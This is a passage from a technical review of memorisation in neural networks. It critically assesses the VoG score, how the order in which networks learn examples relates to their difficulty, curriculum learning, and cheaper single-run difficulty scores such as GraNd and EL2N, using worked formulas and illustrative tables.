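For both datasets, a $t$-test gave a $p$-value below 0.001. If the two groups had the same average VoG, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VoG "effectively surfaces memorized examples". The test shows that the averages differ, but this is only weak evidence that the score can pick out individual images.

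The calculation of the 60% shows how far apart these two things are. Take one shuffled image and one with its original label, both at random. With means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$, the probability that the shuffled one has the higher score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_s-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.85-0.62}{\sqrt{0.75^2+0.54^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.23}{0.92}\right) \approx 0.60,$$

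where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score that had nothing to do with the labels would give 0.50, and a perfect one would give 1.

The $t$-test divides the same difference of 0.23 by a much smaller number, because it asks how precisely the experiment measured the two averages:

$$t = \frac{\mu_s-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2/N_s+\sigma_c^2/N_c}} = \frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.75^2/10{,}000+0.54^2/40{,}000}} = \frac{0.23}{0.008} \approx 29.$$

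The group sizes $N_s$ and $N_c$ appear only in this second formula. With 10 shuffled images and 40 original ones, the same means and standard deviations would give $t \approx 0.9$, which is far from significant, although the score would distinguish the images equally well. With 50,000 images, a difference in means of only 0.026 would have been enough for $p < 0.001$, but a shuffled image would then outscore an original one only about 51% of the time, so the score would be useless in practice.

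A person checking labels would care most about the images with the highest VoG. The top tenth of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images, of which about 2,200 would have shuffled labels, roughly double the 1,000 in a random tenth. But more than half of the images checked would still have their original labels, and the check would miss 78% of all the shuffled labels.

These figures depend on the normal approximation, which is not very good here. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.54 would put one in eight original images below zero, but neither raw scores nor absolute values can be negative. The scores cannot be ordinary class-normalised ones, which would average zero over the training set instead of 0.67. The real distributions are therefore probably skewed, with a long tail of high values, like a log-normal distribution. With the same means and standard deviations,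 a log-normal distribution hardly changes the estimate of how often a shuffled image outscores an original one, giving 61% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for CIFAR-100. But the shuffled share of the top tenth falls to about a third on CIFAR-10 and two fifths on CIFAR-100, so the 45% is better read as somewhere between a third and a half.

The experiment may also understate how well VoG can separate the groups. Shuffling labels among ten classes leaves about one image in ten with its original label, so some of the "shuffled" CIFAR-10 images were correctly labelled. Agarwal and colleagues also seem to have used checkpoints from the whole of training, and using only late ones might have separated the groups better.

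In Feldman and Zhang's results, more than a third of the ordinary CIFAR-100 training images have memorisation scores above 0.25, yet the comparison treats every image with its original label as one that the network did not memorise. Some of the high-VoG images with original labels may be atypical pictures that the network did memorise. If so, VoG could detect memorisation better than it detects wrong labels. The shuffled-label test can't show this, because it doesn't include memorisation scores.

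### Pictures unlike the training data

A network can confidently classify a picture that belongs to none of its classes. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution, and usually report how well a method detects them as an AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random pair, one familiar picture and one unfamiliar, in the right order. The 60% above is the same quantity, though AUROC is usually given on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

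Agarwal and colleagues first compared VoG with nine published methods on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. VoG's average AUROC was 85.4, while seven of the nine methods averaged between 57.5 and 80.6. The other two, at 89.9 and 95.9, were autoencoders, separate networks that learn to compress and reconstruct ordinary digits and so reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. VoG needs only the classifier's checkpoints, not a second network. Its AUROC was also fairly steady across the corruptions, with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with about 30 for several of the lower-scoring methods.

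The paper's summary reports an overall 9.26% improvement in precision over "all other methods". This must be an average, since the two autoencoders had higher precision than VoG. In the published results, VoG's precision at detecting corrupted digits was 85.0, about 8 points (10%) higher than the other nine methods' average of 77.1.

In a second test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its test images from images in five other sets, including CIFAR-100 and pure noise. The rival method was simply the highest probability that the network gives to any label, on the assumption that it will be lower for unfamiliar pictures. The average AUROCs over the five sets were:

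| Network | Highest probability | VoG |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 85.1 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet | 92.8 | 91.5 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe VoG as ahead "by large margins", with a mean gain of 2.62 points. The gain comes from the two networks whose probabilities were a poor guide. VoG performed about equally well on all three networks, so it fell slightly behind the simpler method on the one network where that method was strong. Although pure noise looks nothing like a photograph, VoG was also 7.6 points worse at recognising it on two of the three networks.

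The published account does not make clear whether unfamiliar pictures had high or low VoG in these tests. Agarwal and colleagues treat familiar pictures as the positive class, the one that should score higher, and multiply VoG by −1 when they make unfamiliar pictures the positive class. Taken literally, this treats a low VoG as indicating an unfamiliar picture. A good AUROC shows that the two groups have different scores, but the direction of the difference depends on the sign applied to VoG.

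The remaining test concerns the top of the ranking, and its result is much weaker. ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because networks confidently mislabel them. Agarwal and colleagues found that 30% of these pictures fell in the top quarter of VoG scores and 24% in the bottom quarter. A score unrelated to familiarity would put 25% in each, so a person who inspected the whole top quarter would find barely more of these pictures than in a random quarter. The pictures are an unusually severe test, but Agarwal and colleagues had argued that a reliable auditing tool should work precisely when a network's own confidence is no help, as is the case here.

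### Pairs of sentences

The largest study of VoG on text is by Anand and colleagues, who wanted to know how much training data they could discard. They mostly judged the score by how removing the easiest or hardest examples affected a model's accuracy, but they also published the examples with the lowest and highest scores.

In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, several of the highest-scoring pairs under dataset normalisation were contradictions that depend on one detail. In one pair, two women drink from yellow cups in the first sentence, but the cups are red in the second. In another, a bowl of apples becomes a plate of pears. When scores were normalised within each class, the lowest-scoring pairs were contradictions between unrelated scenes. In four of the ten published examples, the second sentence describes a person or animal sleeping, so the model may have learned that such a sentence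 usually signals a contradiction, regardless of the first sentence. As with cluttered and plain photographs, the examples with high scores are those in which the decisive detail is easy to miss.

SNLI pairs on which the annotators had not agreed a label rank at opposite extremes under the two kinds of normalisation. All ten of the published highest-scoring pairs under class normalisation come from this group, each with a score of 10,000. Under dataset normalisation, pairs from the same group have the lowest scores, all at −0.714. One pair, about a girl in a blue sweater on somebody's shoulders, is in both lists. The extreme scores probably arise because the model has no output for "no label", so these pairs have no meaningful gradient and their raw scores are all the same. Their standard deviation as a class is then practically zero, and dividing by it produces either an enormous number or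 a placeholder. Anyone who looked only at the top of the class-normalised list might have mistaken these missing labels for evidence that VoG detects ambiguity.

When Anand and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 45% of pairs from SNLI, using class normalisation, test accuracy fell about half a point from the 85.52% that the model reached with all the data. Of the five scores they tried, VoG did best compared with random removal, and it was the only one that beat random removal without tuning. Its advantage appeared only when they discarded a lot of data, with no clear difference up to about 10%.

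Anand and colleagues also added wrong labels, as Agarwal and colleagues had done with photographs. At the highest noise level, about 110,000 pairs, or a fifth of the data, had a wrong label. They measured the overlap between these pairs and the easiest pairs according to VoG by dividing the number of pairs in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.11, the same as for a random selection. They conclude that VoG is no better than chance at finding wrong labels in SNLI.

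The comparison covers only the low end of the ranking, and shows that a low VoG is no sign that a label is correct. This is indirect evidence against VoG, because if wrong labels collected at the high end, they should have been scarce at the low end. In the same experiment, at every noise level, removing the highest-scoring pairs left the model with lower accuracy than removing random ones. That would be surprising if most of those pairs had been mislabelled, because removing them should have helped the model.

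### Voice commands and online posts

In the voice-assistant data of Anand and colleagues, rare kinds of request tended to have high scores. Health and fitness requests made up less than 1% of the training data and had a median score of 1.17 with dataset normalisation. Home automation requests made up 12% and had a median of −0.45, although the two domains had equally varied intents. Rarity does not fully explain the scores, since notifications made up only 7% of the data but had almost the same median as home automation.

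They then tested a reduced training set on real users for 11 days. They had removed about half of the historical requests, using an average of VoG and a measure of how varied the wording was. Compared with the full model, the rate of requests that the assistant could not act on fell by 1.2%. But the estimated rate of faulty responses to less common requests rose by 0.6%, a small but statistically significant change. Even a selection that favours high-scoring data can therefore lead to more faulty responses to rare requests.

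Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did not find the same benefit in sexism detection. Their training set had about 23,500 online posts, a fifth of them labelled sexist. Removing between 5% and 30% of the posts by lowest or highest VoG was no better than removing them at random. Beyond 30%, removing the lowest-scoring posts was clearly worse than random removal, the reverse of the SNLI result.

One possible reason is that removing half of the posts at random barely affected performance, so at moderate levels any other selection could hardly do better. This does not explain why VoG did *worse* beyond 30%. The classes were very unequal in size and the labels depended on judgements about implied meaning, whereas SNLI has three classes of similar size and over half a million pairs. Either difference might matter, but the experiment did not test them separately.

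The five highest-scoring posts in Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' study all mention women or gender, and four of them are labelled "non-sexist". This is consistent with a model that relies on words about women and has to learn exceptions, but five posts are too few to establish that or to show much about what a high score means for such posts. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also looked at whether VoG separates the sexist posts that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong, but they write in one sentence that it does and in the next that it does not.

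The scores themselves are also somewhat doubtful. The published extremes are −0.0045 and 0.048, but scores normalised within each class should have a standard deviation of 1. The scores were averaged over three training runs, which could shrink the spread this much only if the values from the different runs almost completely cancelled out.

### A comparison with twelve other scores

Seedat and colleagues ran the broadest independent test that includes VoG. They took MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain few errors, and made some images hard in known ways. They gave some images wrong labels, added noise or changed the texture of others, and replaced some with pictures from an unrelated dataset. To produce atypical images, they shifted the object partly out of the frame or magnified it to twice its size. They then measured how well each of 13 scores detected the altered images, using two types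 of network and three random seeds.

This design can check the rankings in a way that visual inspection cannot, because the researchers know exactly which images should rank high. It also covers wrong labels. The researchers' review of earlier work lists VoG as untested on these, which overlooks the shuffled-label experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, although that experiment compared only group averages and did not measure how well VoG detects wrong labels.

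The scores that did best across the tests track the network's confidence during training, measured by its probabilities or by the margin between the recorded label and the strongest alternative. Seedat and colleagues put VoG in a small group of gradient-based scores with GraNd, which measures the size of the parameter gradient. GraNd and similar scores did well when only a few images were hard, but fell behind simpler methods as the proportion of hard images grew. Differences between scores in the same group were not statistically significant, so VoG probably performed about as well as GraNd.

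Artificial close-ups differ from real ones because a magnified digit is still one the network has seen many times at normal size, while the high-VoG photographs in ImageNet also vary in background, lighting and angle. Even so, atypical images were harder for the scores to detect than random wrong labels or unrelated pictures. For a dataset whose problems are unknown, Seedat and colleagues recommend starting with a score based on confidence.

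## The order in which networks learn examples

The scores that did best in Seedat and colleagues' comparison track a network's confidence during training. They can separate examples because networks become confident about some much sooner than about others. One reason is that a network learns a feature faster when many examples share it, which can be demonstrated in a very small model.

### Why common features come first

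Logistic regression is a classifier with one weight per input feature. It adds up the weights of the features that an example has and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there are two labels and $n$ training examples, each with exactly one feature, and $k$ of the examples share a particular feature and a label. Their margin $z$ is the total in favour of that label, and the classifier gives the label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a larger margin gives a higher probability.

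The loss on each of these examples is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which falls at a rate of $1/(1+e^{z})$ as $z$ rises. Training follows the average loss over all $n$ examples, but only $k$ of them have this feature. For very small steps, the margin therefore grows as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{z}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Multiplying both sides by $1+e^z$ and integrating from $z=0$ at $t=0$ gives

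$$z + e^{z} = 1 + \frac{k}{n}\,t.$$

Since $k$ and $t$ appear only as a product, a feature found in one example takes $k$ times as long to reach any margin as a feature shared by $k$ examples.

We can compare a feature that 100 of $n = 1{,}000$ examples share with one that only a single example has. A probability of 0.9 means $z = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so $(k/n)\,t$ has to reach about 10.2.

| | 100 examples share it | One example has it |
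|---|---|---|
| Time $t$ to reach a probability of 0.9 | 102 | 10,197 |
| Epochs, with batches of one example and a step size of 0.1 | 1 | 102 |
| Probability at $t = 102$ | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Probability at $t = 1{,}000$ | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In this model, every answer matches the example's assigned label from the first step, because nothing pushes an example towards a different label. In photographs, shared features can push an example that way. If the aeroplane mislabelled "bird" has the same shape as 100 pictures labelled "aeroplane", the classifier will give "aeroplane" a probability of nearly 90% by $t = 102$. Only the slowly growing weight of some feature unique to that picture can later change the answer to "bird".

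The derivation explains learning times but not VoG, because logistic regression is linear and all examples with the same label tie.

### Patterns before noise

If a network simply memorised its data one example at a time, no example should be consistently easier than another. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by training a two-layer network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and counting how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce.

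Real images with random labels also differed in difficulty by more than chance would explain, because the images still have features in common and some happen to share a random label with others that look similar.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the networks' functions were by finding the share of validation images for which a small change in the pixels could alter the predicted label. This share was much higher for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data.

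When a dataset contains both true and random labels, test accuracy reflects the order in which the network learns them. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, gave random labels to 20,000 of the 60,000 training digits in MNIST. Test accuracy peaked at around epoch 20, when the network had fitted the true labels but hardly any of the random ones, and then fell as the network fitted the rest of the random labels.

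A network's prediction for a picture can change during training. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and followed the mislabelled pictures through training. The networks first classified many of these pictures by their original labels and only later switched to the random labels, as in the example of the misfiled aeroplane.

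### Forgetting events and a shared order

A network can also get an example wrong after getting it right. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count each change from correct to incorrect as a forgetting event. If an example's results over six epochs are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, it has one forgetting event, and the network learns it for good at epoch 4.

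Toneva and colleagues found that networks forget some examples often and others never, and that whether an example is forgotten carries over from one architecture to another. By using this forgetting history to choose which examples to drop, they could leave out a significant fraction of the training data and still match the best accuracy of the time. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* notes that networks can still end up getting every training example right despite forgetting some along the way.

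The logistic regression model can't produce forgetting, because its margins only rise. Forgetting requires examples to share weights, so that an update helping one picture can worsen the network's answer on another. A picture with many lookalikes is partly protected, since updates for the lookalikes will usually help it too.

Different networks learn examples in a similar order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 using 142 combinations of architecture and training method, and recorded the epoch from which each image was classified correctly until the end of training. The orders were similar among convolutional networks, especially those of the same type, but less similar between convolutional and fully connected networks.

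*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that neural networks learn examples in a similar order, in both training and test sets, on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark. Networks of different architectures start with the same examples, and the more powerful ones may then learn others. But Hacohen and colleagues also built synthetic datasets on which the agreement disappears, and found that other kinds of learning algorithm may learn the same data in a different order. The shared order therefore seems to depend on having both natural data and a neural network, rather than being a fixed property of the images.

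### Simple functions and early layers

How easily a network learns a feature depends only partly on how many examples share it. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compares a large network during training with smaller networks of two, four and six layers, on a task that divides CIFAR images into two groups. The comparison uses mutual information, which measures how much one set of answers reveals about another. Up to some point in training, the small network's answers account for nearly everything the large network has learned about the labels. After that, the large network learns more but keeps what it has in common with the small one. This point comes later when the smaller network is deeper. Depth is a convenient measure of complexity here, but the right measure may differ between datasets and architectures.

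A network can keep a simple rule for the whole dataset and still have forgetting events, because its answers on a few pictures near the rule's boundary can switch between right and wrong.

The theory is firmer for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that these networks, when trained with squared error, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late. A feature that many examples share tends to produce a strong correlation, so this agrees with the logistic regression result but doesn't require each example to have its own feature.

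Baldock and colleagues relate the order in which a network learns examples to prediction depth, the number of layers a trained network takes to settle on its answer. For each layer, they find the 30 training pictures whose representations are most similar to that of the picture being tested, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and continues to match in every later layer. If the labels by layer were "aeroplane", "aeroplane", "bird", "bird" and the final answer was "bird", the prediction depth would be three.

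Networks tend to learn pictures with a low prediction depth early in training. They are also more accurate on new pictures with a low depth, and networks from different training runs more often make the same prediction for them. The correlation between depth and learning time held for every architecture and all four image datasets that Baldock and colleagues tried, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

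Measuring the depth both with and without the picture in the training set distinguishes four extreme cases, which the CIFAR-10 birds illustrate well.

| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ostriches, which are ambiguous until the label is known |
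| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A mislabelled picture usually falls in the second row, because the network quickly classifies it as something else when it has not been trained on the recorded label. A single memorisation score could be high for a picture in any of the last three rows.

For the 100 pictures closest to the ostrich corner, a vote among neighbours at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right 25% of the time. This gain is hard to use because finding these pictures requires networks that have trained on them with their labels, so the same method can't pick out such pictures among new, unlabelled ones.

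### Faster, not strictly first

Liu and colleagues argue that a network learns easy and hard examples at the same time but at different speeds, rather than in the two separate stages that "patterns first, noise later" suggests. In their MNIST experiment, accuracy on the randomly labelled digits rose slightly even in the first few epochs. The derivation is consistent with their argument, because the margin of a singleton starts to rise at $t=0$, however slowly.

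They also compared the parameter gradients of individual examples. The gradients of correctly labelled digits pointed in similar directions, so one update helped many of them. The gradients of randomly labelled digits were much less aligned, but each contributed more on average to the direction of the update. A hard example can therefore have a strong influence on the weights and still be learned slowly, because few other examples move the weights in the same direction.

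To study real labels, Liu and colleagues estimated memorisation scores from a single network, using a method called turn-over dropout. It assigns each training example a fixed half of the network's units and updates only that half on the example. The example's score is the difference in its loss between the two halves. This takes far less computation than training thousands of networks, but the halves share many updates, so the scores are not the same as Feldman and Zhang's.

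They used these scores to select an easy subset and a hard subset of CIFAR-10 of equal size, then trained a network on one and tested it on the other. Training on the easy subset was fast but barely improved accuracy on the hard one, while training on the hard subset was slower but improved accuracy on both.

Liu and colleagues conclude that hard examples are more informative. The failure of the easy subset is partly built into the selection, because a high memorisation score means that networks do badly on an example unless they train on it. The transfer from hard to easy is better evidence, because a low score means only that the rest of the full dataset is enough to learn an easy picture, and here the hard pictures alone were largely enough.

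In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fitting that happens late in training depends on features that few examples share. They studied fine-tuning, where a network already trained on other data is trained further on a new task. They built artificial examples that combined features shared by a whole class, features shared by smaller groups, and one feature unique to each example. Raising the unique feature's share from 30% to 70% increased the final gap between training and validation accuracy from 18.5 to 52.7 percentage points.

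They then interfered with training for 150 updates, by replacing the size of each example's gradient at selected weights with the average size across the batch. The signs stayed the same. The effect depended on when the interference began:

| Training accuracy at the start | Median change in the accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Untrained on the new task | −0.5 |
| 50% | −3.7 |
| 75% | −7.3 |
| 87.5% | −11.8 |
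| 93.75% | −4.9 |

In five runs starting at 75%, the interference lowered training accuracy by 5.4 points and validation accuracy by only 1.0, so most of the fitting it prevented would not have helped on new examples. This supports the idea that networks use widely shared features early and narrower ones later. The effect may have been smaller at 93.75% because training accuracy could rise by at most 6.25 points. The experiments cover only networks that start with useful features from earlier training, and Li and colleagues leave open how far the account applies to training from random weights.

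### The reversal in VoG

The relationship between VoG and test error can reverse depending on the stage of training. Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG separately from checkpoints in the first three epochs and in the last three, and compared each version with the error rate on test images. Images with a higher VoG had a higher error rate when the score came from the late checkpoints, but a lower error rate when it came from the early ones. The networks were still poor at the early stage, with test accuracies of 44.65% on CIFAR-10, 14.16% on CIFAR-100 and 51.87% on ImageNet.

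Agarwal and colleagues explain that early updates depend mostly on easy examples and later updates mostly on difficult ones. The logistic regression model supports part of this. At the start, every example contributes equally to the update, so the weight of a feature shared by 100 examples moves 100 times as fast as the weight of a feature found in only one. By $t = 1{,}000$, a single unusual example contributes about 38 times as much as a common one, because the classifier has nearly finished fitting the common examples.

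The explanation does not yet connect changes in weights to changes in input gradients, or account for test images, which contribute nothing to the weight updates. Early training may mostly change the units that detect common features, so the saliency maps of ordinary pictures change the most. Later, those units may settle, and training may mostly change units that only unusual pictures activate. This is plausible, but the error plots do not test it.

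One detail seems to conflict with the link between low early VoG and high error. Among the CIFAR-100 apples, the pictures with the lowest early VoG were disproportionately red, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as a colour bias in the network. That link implies that red apples should be among the harder ones at that stage, but a network that relies on redness should classify them easily. The pattern across a whole test set need not hold within each class, so an early score for a single picture may not show how hard that picture is to classify.

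According to the main text, the reversal occurs "across all datasets and networks", but according to the appendix, it appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 only when the early stage used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual 0.1. At the usual rate, the first three epochs may already take a network past the stage when common features change fastest. In the logistic regression model, a step size 100 times smaller makes each stage last 100 times as many steps. If this explanation is right, the reversal depends on how much the network has learned, so the number of epochs is a poor guide to when it happens.

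A score computed over all of training combines the two stages, so its ranking of examples can depend on how many checkpoints come from each. In this invented example, an ordinary picture and an unusual one each have a single pixel. The spread is the standard deviation that the raw VoG score uses.

| | Ordinary picture | Unusual picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at three early checkpoints | 0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
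| Gradients at three late checkpoints | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 |
| Spread over the early checkpoints | 0.49 | 0 |
| Spread over the late checkpoints | 0 | 0.24 |
| Spread over all six | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Spread over three early and 30 late checkpoints | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The last row repeats the late pattern ten times and keeps the pictures and early training the same. With six checkpoints, the ordinary picture has the higher score, but with 33, the unusual one does.

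In the CIFAR runs, gradients were computed every 10 epochs, so at most one of about 35 checkpoints falls in the first three epochs, and the early stage should have little weight in a whole-run score. Late checkpoints are the safer choice for finding hard examples, and a whole-run score is difficult to interpret without a list of the checkpoints.

### Longer training and larger models

The average memorisation score should equal the gap between training and test accuracy, so researchers can track this average during training without leaving out any examples. In Li and colleagues' 90 fine-tuning runs of language models, the average gap grew from 12.4 points near epoch 2 to 16.7 points at epoch 10. This suggests that the average memorisation score rose from about 0.12 to about 0.17, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' direct measurements.

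The same rule implies that if two classifiers both fit all of their training data, the one with the better test accuracy has the lower average memorisation score. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the small Inception reached a test accuracy of 85.75% and the small AlexNet 76.07%, so their averages should be about 0.14 and 0.24. A larger image classifier that is also more accurate must therefore memorise less on average, even though it has more capacity to memorise. The scores of individual pictures can still rise, and the average doesn't show which ones do.

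Language models show the opposite trend, at least for word-for-word reproduction. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the share of sequences a model memorised rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The rate also varied by model family. It was nearly 10% for StarCoder and lowest for the first OLMo models. More capable models did not always have higher rates.

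Larger models also seem to reproduce more of the rare texts in their training data, although these remain a minority of the passages they memorise. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses the term "recollection" for memorised passages that are neither heavily duplicated nor follow a predictable pattern. Recollection made up 4.49% of the memorised passages for a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 11.34% for one with 12 billion.

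Counterfactual memorisation also increases with model size in the Pythia family. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* reports that the pattern of memorisation over training in the 12-billion-weight model can be predicted from that in the 410-million-weight model. The models with 70 and 160 million weights are less useful for predicting it.

Results on dataset size are harder to reconcile. In the logistic regression model, a unique feature needs about 102 presentations at a step size of 0.1, whatever the dataset's size, because each such feature has its own weight. Arpit and colleagues found that real networks of fixed size need more epochs to fit a larger dataset, and that the increase is much steeper when the dataset contains noise. That makes sense if arbitrary examples compete for the same weights.

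But Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, report that the number of presentations per example can fall as the dataset grows, even when the inputs and labels share no structure. They used convolutional networks with random labels or pixels, so differences in architecture and capacity may explain the disagreement. Neither result fits a lookup table that stores every example separately. Training on some arbitrary input-label pairs may give a network features that make other pairs easier to store, but Attri and Guth do not establish the mechanism.

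### Can a better order improve training?

Curriculum learning is based on the idea that showing networks easy examples first might save time, since networks learn those faster. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks to test this on image datasets. They ranked the training images by C-score and trained each network on a growing share of the ranked images, following one of 180 schedules. They tried three orders for each schedule: easy first, hard first and random. The random order served as a control, because it also starts with a small dataset but ignores difficulty.

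Wu and colleagues found that no order of examples significantly improved on ordinary training when networks trained for the equivalent of 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Many schedules beat the average of the ordinary runs, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck. The researchers therefore ran ordinary training 540 times and selected its best results in the same way, and the advantage disappeared. The best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

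Easy-first training did help when training was limited to the equivalent of about five epochs, and it helped more at about one epoch. But the comparison leaves out the computation needed to rank the examples. Calculating the C-score requires training many networks, so the curriculum saves computation only if the scores already exist or a score that takes less computation works equally well.

Easy-first training also performed best by a large margin when 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were random. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules effectively ignored all the noisy examples throughout training, so most of the benefit probably came from filtering out bad labels rather than from the order itself.

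The hard-first order made networks learn difficult images sooner. The easy-first order left the order of learning much as it was in ordinary training, which may be why it had so little effect on clean data when networks had plenty of time to train.

Order could matter more for language models, which often see each text only once. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* trained models with 14 million to one billion weights on a fixed set of texts totalling 300 billion tokens. It compared a random order with up to three rankings of the texts: by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency and by the variety of verbs. The correlations between these rankings and the models' average loss on a text ranged from 0.62 to 0.76.

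A statistical analysis of the weights showed that the 14-million-weight models went through the same phases in the same sequence under every order, and the curricula changed only how long each phase lasted. For the smallest models, the rankings made the parameter gradients less noisy and prevented the output layer from deteriorating late in training, as it did with random order. These benefits had mostly disappeared by 410 million weights, and they would not have been visible in runs of up to 60 billion tokens.

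Reversing the verb-variety ranking removed much of the accuracy advantage. The gains were also uneven. Ordering by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question construction by about nine points on average, but ordering by frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points.

These results also don't isolate the effect of difficulty, because sorting the texts changed which sources came first. The frequency order, for instance, put more material from the programming sites GitHub and StackExchange near the beginning. Texts with low scores tended to be code, structured data and specialised vocabulary, so a small model that started with the "easy" texts also started with different subject matter.

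## Cheaper measures taken from a single training run

Networks quickly learn features that many examples share and slowly learn features found in only one, so the record of a single training run may show which examples a network had to memorise. This evidence is indirect, so it can replace the memorisation score only if tests show that the two agree or a theorem connects them.

### The size of the gradient and the size of the error

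Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find out within a few epochs which training examples a network could do without. Their first score, GraNd, is the average length of an example's parameter gradient at a chosen moment $t$ of training:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t;x,y)\rVert\big].$$

The average is over networks trained from different random starts. To justify the score, Paul and colleagues ask how much one example in a batch can change the loss on some other example $(x^*,y^*)$. If $g$ and $g^*$ are the parameter gradients of the two examples, a small step of size $\eta$ on the first changes the loss on the second by about $\eta\,|g \cdot g^*|$, which is at most $\eta\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert$. An example with a short gradient can therefore change the loss on the others only slightly at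 that point in training. An example with a long gradient may also have little effect, because its gradient may be nearly orthogonal to those of the other examples.

Their second score, EL2N, replaces the gradient with the network's error. The softmax function turns the raw scores $f_k$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the loss is $-\ln p_y$. Differentiating the loss with respect to each raw score gives $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. By the chain rule,

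$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_\theta f_k.$$

Suppose that the gradients $\nabla_\theta f_k$ of the different raw scores are at right angles to each other and all have the same length $s$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the sum is then $s\sqrt{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2}$. If $s$ is also about the same for every picture, it does not affect the ranking, which leaves

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert p(x;\theta_t) - y\rVert\big].$$

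Paul and colleagues find that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs. The table applies it to three photographs labelled "bird". The probabilities are invented and represent the output of one network early in training, with only three possible labels.

| Photograph | Bird, aeroplane, ship | Error for each label | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird on a branch | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.10, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.13 |
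| Gull seen from below | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | −0.70, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Aeroplane labelled "bird" | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | −0.98, 0.97, 0.01 | 1.38 |

For the gull, the calculation is $\sqrt{0.49+0.36+0.01} \approx 0.93$. If $s$ were 50, the three gradients would have lengths of about 6, 46 and 69. The error is largest, at $\sqrt{2}$ or about 1.41, when the network assigns probability 1 to a wrong label.

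Paul and colleagues averaged each score over ten runs, because a single run gives a less reliable ranking. They could then drop the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores at epoch 20 and train new networks without losing test accuracy. For CIFAR-100, they report in their introduction that removing a quarter of the data lowered accuracy by 1%, but they report no loss in their list of contributions. Accuracy fell sharply at extreme levels of pruning, perhaps because the remaining examples no longer covered some large subpopulations.

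The highest-scoring images were not always the most useful. When Paul and colleagues trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images.

### Does EL2N measure memorisation?

Studies disagree about whether these single-run measures correlate with memorisation scores. Paul and colleagues reported no correlation between memorisation values and GraNd, EL2N or forgetting events for ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-100. But Sorscher and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score in 2022, according to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026).

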